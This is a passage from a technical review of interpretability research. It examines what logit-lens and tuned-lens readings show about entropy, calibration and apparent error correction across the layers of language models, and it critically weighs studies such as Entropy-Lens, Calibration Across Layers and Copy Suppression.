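In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy of logit-lens readings at every layer of twelve models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a blank prompt and averaged over the tokens it generated. GPT models had high entropy in the first layers and gradually became more certain. In Llama models, entropy started low, rose to a long plateau, and fell only near the last layers. Models of different sizes within a family followed nearly the same entropy curve when plotted against relative depth.

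They interpret a rise in entropy as the model considering more candidates for the next token, and a fall as the model ruling some out. To test this, they counted the tokens in the smallest set that covers 60% of the probability. In two Llama and two Gemma models, changes in entropy from one layer to the next had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in that count. Entropy is therefore a fair stand-in for the number of candidates in the logit-lens distribution, but the test doesn't show that the model uses those candidates, since both measures are computed from that distribution. The low entropy in the first layers of Llama models is another reason for caution. After a layer or two on a blank prompt, a model has little basis for a confident prediction, so the low entropy probably reflects how early hidden states line up with the unembedding more than it reflects confidence.

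The curves also depend on the text. Ali and colleagues gave six models short stories with an instruction to continue the story, count its words or name its main idea. A simple classifier that compared entropy curves told the three tasks apart with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The layer that is least certain on one task may not be the least certain on another.

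Other measurements show different patterns across layers. *RKSC* (2026), which proposes a way to skip late layers, reports that entropy in Qwen2.5-7B falls almost steadily. On held-out science problems, it changed by less than 0.06 bits over the last nine of 28 layers, without a late drop like Llama's. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports that matrix entropy peaks near layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but this measures how hidden states spread over directions and does not involve predicted tokens.

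Ali and colleagues also tested whether the layers that raise entropy matter for the answer. For each question in MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, they skipped the layers where entropy rose most or fell most. In the Llama models, skipping just the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping the layers that raised entropy also reduced accuracy more than skipping those that lowered it, but in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B it reduced accuracy less.

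But the Llama result may have little to do with entropy. Entropy in those models starts low and rises to a high plateau, so the largest rise probably comes early, and early layers are hard to do without for other reasons. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on MMLU. When they scored the models by the likelihood of each answer option, accuracy fell mainly when they removed the earliest layers. Ali and colleagues' comparison, which skipped layers at random, doesn't control for this effect of layer position.

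Song and colleagues' main finding is that the scoring method changes which layers seem to matter. When they had the same two models write out answers to the same questions, removing middle and deep layers also caused large losses. A researcher who used only likelihoods would have concluded that most of the network was dispensable. Their experiments involve no lens, but the warning applies to lens studies too, because most of these score a single answer letter. A layer that adds nothing to the choice of letter may still be needed to produce a long answer.

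### Overconfidence in the late layers

Calibration is the agreement between stated probability and how often the prediction is right. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by their confidence, usually the probability of the top answer. It then averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

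$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Suppose the six-layer model answers 100 questions, each with the confidence shown in the table (92% in the top answer at layer 5 and 83% at layer 6), and gets 83 of them right. The calibration error is 9 percentage points at layer 5 and zero at layer 6, although both layers give the same answers. Layer 6 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help find the 17 mistakes because it is 83% for every question. A method can therefore improve calibration without making confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse.

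Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, found this pattern of late correction in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. They applied the logit lens after every layer and measured accuracy and calibration error on MMLU. On the humanities questions, accuracy stayed near the 25% of random guessing until layer 22, rose, and levelled off at layer 26. Calibration error rose over layers 25 to 28 and then fell until the last layer, while accuracy hardly changed. They call this fall a confidence correction phase, in which the model becomes less overconfident after its answers have settled.

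A similar phase appeared on MMLU in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, though its sharpness varied. It was not visible on four other datasets, which cover grammar, cause and effect, film reviews and common misconceptions. Accuracy on these kept improving through the late layers, so a change in calibration could result from better answers. Phi-2 was persistently underconfident on the misconceptions dataset. The phase is well established only for knowledge questions on which accuracy stops improving before the last few layers.

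Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, repeated the measurement on fake-news detection. They tested instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on three datasets and found the overshoot and correction in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, LLaMA-3-8B ended with 87% accuracy and a calibration error of only 1.6 points.

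The two papers don't seem to score early layers in the same way. Singh and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if the right letter ranked first in the whole vocabulary. Middle layers often ranked an ordinary word first, so accuracy was near zero before the answer emerged. Joshi and colleagues report 25% accuracy for early layers, which is what choosing at random among four letters would give. The difference probably doesn't affect the main result, because when Singh and colleagues also computed confidence over the answer letters alone, their large effects changed by at most about 5 points.

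They then tested the models on articles rewritten by GPT-3.5, with fake news in the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and real news in the style of a tabloid. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, and calibration error rose by 23 to 35 points, but confidence stayed near 95% through the upper layers. Sensational or emotional rewriting caused nearly all of the decline in accuracy and calibration, while neutral rewriting changed the calibration error by at most 10 points.

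If the late layers lowered confidence by checking the answer, they should have lowered it most on these articles, where the models were often wrong. The result fits better with a general adjustment that happens to suit ordinary text. But the rewritten articles may be so unusual that the models would do badly on any task involving them. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't run the control experiment that would test it.

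### What lowers confidence near the output

Joshi and colleagues looked for a direction in the hidden state that controls confidence. They took the change that each of the last three layers of Phi-2 makes to the hidden state, scaled each change to length one, and averaged them:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31} \frac{h_i - h_{i-1}}{\lVert h_i - h_{i-1}\rVert}$$

Adding a small multiple of this vector to the hidden state while the model ran reduced calibration error without reducing accuracy. A vector computed from the humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on the misconceptions dataset. Similar vectors did not consistently help in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B.

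The vector $\hat{c}$ is defined as the average of what the last layers add, so inserting it gives the model more of their usual effect. The experiment shows that the shared part of these updates can reduce Phi-2's confidence, but the updates may do other things as well. The result can be explained without assuming, as the researchers do, that the vector is part of a separate subspace for confidence.

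*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes a more specific mechanism. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a few neurons, called entropy neurons, have unusually large output vectors that hardly change any logit directly. This is because the vectors lie almost entirely in a subspace of about a dozen of the model's 768 dimensions, which the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Their output still makes the hidden state longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink. The model becomes less confident but keeps nearly the same ranking of tokens.

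Outlier dimensions distort lens readings by the same arithmetic, but entropy neurons change the model's actual output.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, then repeated this with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor removed a large part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. When a model continues a passage that repeats earlier text, these neurons make it less certain, which limits its loss if the repetition stops.

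Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. These neurons move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text, which the model tends to rely on when it has little other information.

A logit-lens reading taken before the last layer leaves out the contribution of that layer's neurons, so it will look too confident wherever they would have reduced confidence. The last layer's neurons can explain only part of the correction in Phi-2, because calibration error starts to fall about three layers before the end. Joshi and colleagues tested the role of the ignored directions by deleting the weakest 5%, 10% and 15% of the unembedding's components. Calibration error changed little, and they concluded that these directions play a supporting role. But the deletion doesn't disable entropy neurons. Normalisation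 happens before the unembedding, so these neurons still lengthen the hidden state and shrink the logits. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the final correction comes from them.

### Would the overconfidence survive a tuned lens?

Joshi et al. and Singh et al. both used the logit lens, which cannot adjust an earlier layer's scale. The rise and fall in confidence could therefore come from the lens rather than from the model's computation.

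Once accuracy has levelled off, an ideal tuned lens can't be more overconfident on average than the final output. The lens averages the final distributions that a hidden state leads to, so its top probability is on average no higher than the final output's. If a state at layer 5 of the worked example always led to 83% for C at layer 6, the lens would already give C 83% at layer 5.

A real tuned lens could make this correction. The constant vector in its affine map can include a component that the unembedding ignores, which makes the state longer and lowers confidence, as an entropy neuron does. But researchers train the lens on general text, where answer letters after multiple-choice questions are rare, and the same map has to work for every kind of text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that training a whole model with cross-entropy loss should produce calibrated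 answers on data like the training data, if the model can easily predict its own distribution of answers. A tuned lens minimises a similar loss, so it may not stay calibrated on exam questions, which are unlike most of its training text.

*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) comes closest to a test. Kim and colleagues used tuned lenses on five models, including Llama-3-8B, and eleven sets of questions, including MMLU. At each layer, they recorded the probability of the model's eventual answer among the answer letters. The average rose abruptly, at similar layers for right and wrong answers, and then stayed well above the average for the other options. They describe no late fall in confidence, which makes it less likely that the overshoot survives. However, they did not compute calibration error by layer, and an average over eleven datasets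 could hide a small dip on one of them.

Comparing the two lenses' calibration errors on the same questions would settle the matter, but none of these studies did so. If the overshoot appeared only with the logit lens, it would be wrong to say that the model is overconfident at layer 28 and then corrects itself. But a model stopped at layer 28 would still give overconfident answers when using its own unembedding, so Joshi and colleagues' warning against relying on confidence from intermediate layers would hold for anyone who uses the logit lens to decide when to stop.

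### Can earlier layers be better calibrated than the last?

Other experiments seem to conflict with this, because calibration improved when they included layers before the last. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called EAGLE. The model first answers a question and then receives a prompt to rate, from 0 to 9, how likely its answer is to be correct. At the position just before the rating, EAGLE decodes the hidden states of the last several layers with the unembedding and averages the logits. It converts the averaged logits into probabilities for the ten digits and uses the probability-weighted average rating as the confidence.

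Using several layers instead of the last layer alone reduced Llama3 8B's calibration error from 18.8 to 1.7 points on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and from 22.7 to 7.6 points on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Qwen2.5 7B improved less on TriviaQA, from 30.5 to 22.1 points.

The comparisons by Xiao and colleagues suggest that adding layers barely changes the model's top-ranked rating but spreads probability over lower ratings, which brings the average confidence down towards the accuracy. When they used the top-ranked digit instead of the average rating, adding layers didn't help: the error on TriviaQA was 27.9 points with one layer and 28.3 with several. Llama3 8B gets about 71% of these questions right, so an error of 28 points is roughly what would result if it rated nearly every answer 9. This explanation is simpler than the paper's own conclusion that the layers together reflect the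 model's internal belief more faithfully than the last layer does.

Dividing all logits by a single number, called a temperature, can also soften a distribution in this way. The researchers tuned EAGLE's settings on separate data, so the number of layers may have served the same purpose. The results also depend heavily on how the layers are averaged. When the researchers averaged probabilities instead of logits, the calibration error on TriviaQA was 63.5 points. Accuracy was 71%, so an error that large must come mostly from confidence that is far too low.

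The method sometimes separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than its rivals, although the gains should be large if the earlier layers supplied better information about correctness. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.615, compared with 0.606 for asking the model whether its answer is true. The gains were larger in some other cases, such as 0.704 for Llama3 70B on TriviaQA against 0.662 for the best rival. On MMLU, Llama3 8B reached a calibration error of 0.4 points with an AUROC of 0.551, so its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated but did little to identify mistakes. Xiao and colleagues also found that the useful layers were the last few, so the method does not support the idea that the middle layers provide a better measure of correctness.

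*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, from more than 100 languages and eight families of models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On a translated version of MMLU, LLaMA3 had a calibration error of 4.6 points in English and an average of 23.1 points in the other languages. The researchers also compared the probability each layer gave to the model's final answer with whether that answer was right. For most languages other than English, some layer in the last quarter of the network was better calibrated than the output.

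Choosing the single best layer on validation data reduced LLaMA3's error on separate test questions from 22.4 to 14.3 points. Averaging a different set of layers for each language, a method called LACE, reduced it to 6.0. LACE requires identifying the language and having some questions with known answers in that language. Averaging one fixed set of layers, which doesn't require identifying the language, reduced the error to 11.8.

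Some of this improvement would appear even if the earlier layers had no better information. The probability of the final answer is close to zero in early layers. If the model ends up overconfident, that probability must pass the model's accuracy as it rises, and a layer near that point can look well calibrated. This may have happened with LLaMA3 on mathematics problems in Bengali, where it got 18% right and its calibration error was 66.0 points at the last layer but 1.6 at layer 23. A layer that gave every answer 18% confidence would have just as low a calibration error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues also picked the lowest error over all layers for this comparison, which favours the earlier layers.

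AUROC helps tell the two explanations apart, because passing through the right average level doesn't improve the ranking of right over wrong answers. For Aya, a multilingual model that is overconfident in every language, the best single layer had a lower calibration error than the output but also a slightly lower AUROC (0.667 instead of 0.683), so the crossing could account for the lower calibration error. AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.714 for LLaMA3, and from 0.652 to 0.794 for LLaMA-3.1-70B with LACE. In these models, the late-intermediate layers seem to contain information about correctness that the output probabilities partly lose.

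Zhou and colleagues suggest that the last layers turn a representation shared between languages into output shaped by mostly English training. Consistent with this, the gap between English and other languages was largest in LLaMA3 and small in Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages. The researchers did not test the explanation by changing any model's training.

In English, Zhou and colleagues found that calibration improved steadily up to the last layer, which is hard to reconcile with the late overshoot that Joshi and colleagues saw in Llama-3-8B. Several differences in method may contribute to this conflict. Joshi and colleagues judged each layer by its own top answer, whereas Zhou and colleagues tracked the final answer's probability back through the layers. Zhou and colleagues also put eight worked examples in each prompt, and their formula for decoding a layer has no final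 normalisation, which would change every probability before the output. Both studies found that, for English multiple-choice questions, the output is better calibrated than the layers just before it.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden states of several open models to estimate confidence, and compared them with the confidence that the models stated in words. The probes did better in all three subject areas tested. Their calibration was typically best around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in the last layers. A probe can use any information about correctness in the hidden state, including information that has no effect on the probability of the answer token. It can therefore do well in the middle layers even if the logit lens is poorly calibrated there.

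## Are wrong early guesses errors that later layers correct?

The top-ranked token in an early layer usually differs from the model's final prediction. It would make sense to call this change a correction if the early layer encoded that token as a prediction and later layers detected the error. But the readings can be identical when the early layer does not yet encode a prediction and the lens ranks common words highest by default.

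### Common words in the first layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) measured which tokens models guess early and how often those guesses change. They cut passages from English Wikipedia at random points and used tuned lenses to find the top-ranked next token at every layer of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They also sorted each model's vocabulary by frequency. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text, and tokens outside the top thousand make up 35% to 40%.

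In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens on more than 75% of passages, compared with about a third for the final prediction. In Llama3-8B, the share fell from 57% to 30%. The other two models showed a similar trend.

The flip rate is the share of a layer's top guesses that differ from the final prediction. In the first layer of both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, it was about 80% for guesses that were common tokens. First-layer guesses outside the thousand most common tokens almost always flipped. Flip rates were lower in later layers.

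These figures imply that most replacements for common tokens are rarer tokens. Out of 100 passages, Pythia-6.9B starts with a common token on about 75, keeps it on 15 and replaces it on 60. It ends with a common token on about 33, including the 15 it kept, so at most 18 of the 60 replacements can be other common tokens and at least 42 must be rarer.

A flip rate can't count corrections, because it treats a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong or from one wrong token to another. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) separate "fixes" from "breaks" between adjacent layers. They tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right, on ten maths problems. However, they count a token as correct if it matches the text the model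 eventually wrote. Agreement with that text rises with depth, so fixes have to outnumber breaks overall, even if the model's answer to the problem is wrong.

### Did the model guess, or did the lens?

Gupta and colleagues argue that the model itself makes the early guesses, in a process they call "guess-then-refine". In the first layers, attention has not yet gathered much context and the model has not yet retrieved the facts it needs, so its best guess is a common word. Later layers then refine that guess.

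The lens's early predictions may instead reflect base rates. An ideal tuned lens averages the final predictions that a hidden state can lead to, so it ranks common words first whenever the state holds little information, even if no layer has made a guess.

This would also explain why common words appear much more often among the early guesses than among the final ones. Suppose a state holds no information, and the model's final predictions give "the" 5% on average, more than any other token. The ideal lens then gives "the" 5% on every passage. This matches the average of the final predictions, but it makes "the" the top guess on every passage.

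The first-layer state holds some information. If it held none, the lens would always make the same guess, which would match the final prediction only as often as the model chooses that token. "The" makes up 4% to 5% of the text, so the 20% match rate for common guesses is probably higher than a fixed guess would achieve. The information may be the current word. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that a tuned lens on a 12-layer model gets the actual next token right 9% of the time after the first layer and 39% after the last. "Lincoln" already ranks first after "Abraham" at the first layer. So the lens may be showing typical continuations of the current word, which for many words are common tokens like "the".

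Gupta and colleagues offer several reasons to think that the guesses belong to the model. They averaged the probability of each token over many passages and found that the tuned lens's averages in Pythia-6.9B match the final layer's, so the lens doesn't give common words too much probability overall. But an ideal lens has this property for any model. With $q^*(h)$ for the ideal lens's output and $P$ for the final distribution, as before,

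$$\mathbb{E}\big[q^*(h)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[P\mid h]\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[P]$$

The averages would match even if the early layers did nothing. Gupta and colleagues also point out that common words dominate only in the early layers, even though the lens is trained with the same loss function at every layer. The base-rate explanation predicts this too, because later states hold more information about the output.

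As a check, they trained a new tuned lens for Pythia-6.9B in which the token "the" contributed a thousandth of its usual amount to the loss. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers.

This is a surprising result if we take the change in the loss literally. Suppose the model's average probability for "the" is $p$, and the term for "the" in the loss has weight $w$. For a state with no information, the loss is lowest when

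$$q(\text{the}) = \frac{w\,p}{w\,p + 1 - p}$$

With $p$ = 5% and $w$ = 1/1000, this is about 0.005%. An ideal lens would almost never rank "the" first, so something other than the training signal for "the" must have kept it near the top.

The state might really encode "the", as Gupta and colleagues conclude, or the lens's predictions might reflect base rates. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, a single direction in the unembedding approximately encodes how common each token is. A lens that learns to move uninformative states along this direction, to predict commas and other common tokens, would also raise "the". The check therefore excludes the simplest kind of bias, in which "the" ranks first only because the lens was trained to predict it so often, but it doesn't exclude the base-rate explanation.

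The logit lens doesn't settle the matter either. The lens itself isn't trained, so it can't learn base rates, and in the same early layers its top-ranked token is usually outside the thousand most common. If the model's early guesses were in a form that the final unembedding could decode, we would expect those top tokens to be common words. But the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, and tens of thousands of tokens belong to the rarest group, so a nearly random reading would usually pick one of them.

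Models do fall back on common words at the output. Liu and colleagues split the final prediction into a part that depends on token frequency and a part that depends on context:

$$p(v\mid\text{context}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{unigram}}(v)^{\lambda}\;L_{\text{context}}(v)$$

Here $p_{\text{unigram}}(v)$ is the token's frequency in the training text, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the prediction relies on it. In Llama models, $\lambda$ starts high and falls as a passage goes on. In the 1B model, where this was tested, it stays high if the tokens are in random order. In the 3B model, it jumps back up where the text switches from one article to another. Lowering $\lambda$ inside Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved its answers to school maths problems, so this part of the final state affects the model's output.

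These measurements use the last layer's state, though, so they make it plausible that a model could guess common words early but don't show that any early layer does. The base-rate explanation accounts for all of Gupta and colleagues' readings with fewer assumptions about the model. It therefore seems the better default until someone changes a supposed early guess inside a model and finds that later layers respond.

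The same problem affects part of their claim that models need fewer layers for easier words. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. But a lens that shows "the" in early layers on most passages will also show it early on passages where "the" is the final prediction, so the early match isn't by itself evidence that the word needed fewer layers.

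This objection applies less to the experiment on facts. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a three-token answer, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens are often predictable from the words just before them, as "City" is after "New York", but the model has to recall the fact to predict the first token.

### Gathering the options, then choosing between them

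Gupta and colleagues describe two stages in how models answer questions with a fixed set of answers. They gave the models four worked examples followed by a question, and tracked the average rank of each valid answer across the layers. The tasks included MMLU, with answers A to D, and a sentiment task with the answers "positive" and "negative". In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid answers rose to the top of the vocabulary ranking. In the later layers, the models changed which valid answer ranked first.

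On MMLU, these stages match the two parts of the entropy calculation in the previous section: whether a letter comes next, and which letter. The worked examples make the first part easy to predict because all their answers are letters.

Gupta and colleagues interpret the second stage as reasoning between the options, but the readings for Pythia-6.9B give this limited support. On MMLU, the model's middle layers favoured A on average and its late layers favoured C and D. On the sentiment task, it favoured "positive" until the last layer. Models of Pythia-6.9B's size and generation usually score close to chance on MMLU, so some of the switching may reflect a changing bias towards particular letters rather than progress on the question.

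They also tested the stages with activation patching, which doesn't need a lens, by copying hidden states from a sentiment question into a run on an MMLU question. If the copied state already contains the set of valid answers, it should push the model towards "positive" or "negative". If it comes from a layer before that set has formed, the remaining layers should still be able to identify a letter as the required answer. The first stage ends at the layer where the effect of patching changes.

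Gupta and colleagues compared this with a prediction from the tuned lens, the first layer at which valid answers fill all the top ranks (the top four for MMLU and the top two for sentiment). The prediction was good in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but in Llama3-8B the predicted layer was too late. On the sentiment task, Llama3-8B ranked "neutral" among its top two, although it was not an option. On MMLU, it had three of the four letters at the top, sometimes with a lowercase letter among them. The model seems to gather answers of the right kind first and narrow them down to the exact options later.

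The patching test is good evidence that the type of answer becomes fixed partway through the network. It is weaker evidence that the model chooses among the options afterwards, because a late state from a sentiment question may contain the chosen answer as well as the set of options. Patching between two MMLU questions with different correct letters would show whether late states contain only the options or the chosen answer too.

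### What a real correction requires

A change in the top token is too weak a criterion for a correction. A better one has three requirements:

- The model represents the early answer and uses it. Transplanting the state should carry the answer into another context, or changing it should affect later computation in the original run.
- Later layers receive or compute evidence against that answer. Removing the evidence should leave the early answer in place.
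- Some identifiable component overturns the answer. Disabling that component should bring the early answer back.

The first-layer guesses that Gupta and colleagues found don't meet this standard, because tuned-lens readings can't establish any of the three. The same is true of the "million" that nostalgebraist found in GPT-2, which we know only from a logit-lens reading. Several other cases come closer to meeting the standard.

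### A head that suppresses copied words

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced one kind of change to a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7. An attention block has several heads, and each moves information between positions in its own way. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit at the current position, which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

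The researchers sampled the predictions that the head affected most and found that 80% of the sample followed this pattern. They then removed everything the head does except suppressing tokens that the model is already predicting and that appear earlier in the text. This suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the output over ordinary web text.

The head L10H7 responds to the early prediction. McDougall and colleagues showed this with sentences in which John and Mary go shopping and Mary then gives something to John. The text stops just before the recipient's name, so the correct next word is "John". Three earlier heads copy "John" towards the output. When the researchers disabled those heads, L10H7 and a similar head had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the later parts of the model's compensation for the damage.

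But "John" is the right answer, and the two heads normally lower its score. They act because a token is both predicted and present in the text, whether or not there is evidence against it, so they don't meet the evidence requirement. The head reduces GPT-2's errors on average because the model copies too confidently and the head weakens copying in general, without detecting particular mistakes.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of training, fits this interpretation. It identified heads that lower the logit of a wrongly repeated name in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, replacing the head's output with its average weakened the preference for the correct name more than doing the same to any other head. The suppression developed later in training than the copying it counters, as one would expect if the models first learned a useful but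 excessive tendency to copy and then learned to limit it.

### Layers that undo the layer before

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposition between layers on a much larger scale by comparing the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream. If each layer only added new information, these vectors would be roughly perpendicular or point the same way. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, they pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

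To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, the researchers scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down before the next layer received it. The next layer opposed the contribution more strongly when it was scaled up and less strongly when it was scaled down. Further analysis showed that the next layer cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others, rather than shrinking them all.

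One possible explanation is that a layer adds several features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. At the last token of "1,808,202", a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". Patrawala and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it. Their experiments concern directions in the hidden state and don't show that any of the cancelled content was an answer. GPT-2 also doesn't show the effect, but its intermediate predictions still flip, so flips don't depend on it.

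### Wrong preferences in the middle layers

The best candidate for a real correction comes from *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026). Deng wrote 278 pairs of contexts that differ only in a detail that reverses the answer, such as a negation. At each layer, Deng measured how far one answer's logit exceeded the other's in each context, then subtracted the second context's margin from the first's.

Suppose the right answer is "open" in the first context and "closed" in the second. If a layer scores "open" above "closed" by 1 in the first and by 3 in the second, subtracting the second margin from the first gives −2. The negative result means that the change in context shifts the layer's scores in the wrong direction, even though "open" ranks higher in both. A general bias towards the more common word adds equally to both margins and cancels out, so this measure largely avoids the base-rate problem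 in Gupta and colleagues' readings.

In many models, the difference favoured the wrong answer in the middle layers and the right answer at the output. Deng then copied middle-layer states into a neutral prompt, and these pushed the model towards the wrong answer there too. So the states contain a preference for the wrong answer that can affect a model's output.

The transplants also showed how misleading a lens can be. For Llama-3-8B, the logit lens gave a wrong preference of 0.72, but the transplants gave only 0.023. For Qwen2.5-7B, the transplants gave a much larger effect, about 0.30. A tuned lens trained on general text still showed the wrong preference, while one trained on prompts like those in the test showed less of it. Deng thinks the specialised training made the second lens mask the effect. The weaker preference may also mean that the middle-layer state already contains information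 that predicts the right answer, alongside whatever favours the wrong one.

Deng tested whether late layers correct the answer by reducing what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. On questions about who did what to whom, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer on 29.3% of the third of items with the strongest early preference for the wrong answer, and on 3.4% of those with the weakest. On the negation items, overall accuracy fell only from 98% to 95% even when these layers added nothing. The late layers thus matter mainly for items that looked wrong earlier, as expected if later layers correct early errors.

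However, most of the items with a strong wrong preference kept their answer, so their preference probably changed before the last 15% of layers. The experiment also points only to a group of layers, not to a component with a known function, and it doesn't identify the evidence that changes the preference. The transplants show that the state can produce the wrong answer in another context, but not that later layers used that answer in the original run. This is one researcher's work on short, artificial contexts, and most of the experiments come from a single run. It gives good reason to think that some changes are real corrections, at least in Qwen2.5 models, but it doesn't establish the mechanism.

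### Do later layers have anything new to correct with?

To correct an early answer, later layers need evidence against it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether later layers in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models compute anything new. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and measured how much each skip changed what every later layer added.

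Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had large effects on later layers, much larger than skipping one in the second half, although both changed the current prediction about equally. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier positions had almost no effect on predictions at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens predictions also started to move quickly towards the final distribution at around the model's midpoint. The researchers conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction, using information already in the residual stream.

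The influential layers were at about the same depth for easy and hard maths problems, and for questions that required more or fewer steps of reasoning. The researchers also trained linear maps from the layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B to those of Qwen2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers.

This result does not necessarily contradict Gupta and colleagues' claim that models use more depth for harder predictions, because the two groups measured different things. A model can run the same computation every time and still have some answers reach the top of the ranking at later layers than others. The causal experiments are better evidence of how much computation the layers do, though they cover only a few examples for each result.

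If Csordás and colleagues are right, late layers can change the top token by reweighing information already gathered from the prompt, but they are unlikely to correct a mistake by drawing new information from it. Deng's results are compatible with this, since the information needed for the right answer may already be present while the wrong answer ranks higher.

### Context that arrives too late

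In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) studied errors consistent with this account. They gave Gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned model from Google, contexts such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." and asked whether the bank is a geographical feature or a financial institution. Other questions were about a country whose capital had supposedly been renamed, or the gender of a person in a given profession. Adding irrelevant sentences to the prompt made the model much less accurate.

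One explanation for the errors is a race between two processes. When a passage mentions a fishing rod and a "bank", the model has to combine the two at the word "bank" to find the right meaning. At the same time, it is moving information from "bank" to the tokens of the question. If it does this before the meaning is settled, the answer relies on the wrong meaning or on none.

Their experiments suggest that the question tokens stop collecting information around layer 20, about halfway through the network. At about the same depth, the logit lens begins to separate questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong. The researchers also blocked attention to parts of the prompt, five layers at a time. Blocking the sentence about the fishing rod reduced accuracy, and blocking the irrelevant sentences improved it. Both effects appeared only in roughly the first half of the layers.

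They then copied the hidden state of "bank" from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same run, which made more of the answers correct. This worked about as well when they held the copied state fixed through the layers in between, so the benefit came from having the right meaning sooner and not from extra processing. Random changes to the state helped far less. In each case, the researchers tried many combinations of layers and counted a pair of questions as solved if any combination worked. The results therefore show that supplying the right state earlier can correct many errors, but they don't show how often a practical method would correct them.

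In these cases, the model computes the evidence against its answer at the position of "bank", but only after the layers that could have carried it to the question have run. A lens on the final token would show a preference for the wrong answer that later layers never correct, even though the model has by then computed the right meaning at "bank".

Some errors form even earlier. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined 73 sound clips that a model interpreted correctly from the audio but got wrong from a text caption. In 58.9% of the caption runs, the wrong concept was dominant by 20% of the network's depth, and it usually stayed dominant. But the sample includes only caption runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it excludes any early errors that later layers corrected.

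## When do later layers replace a right answer with a wrong one?

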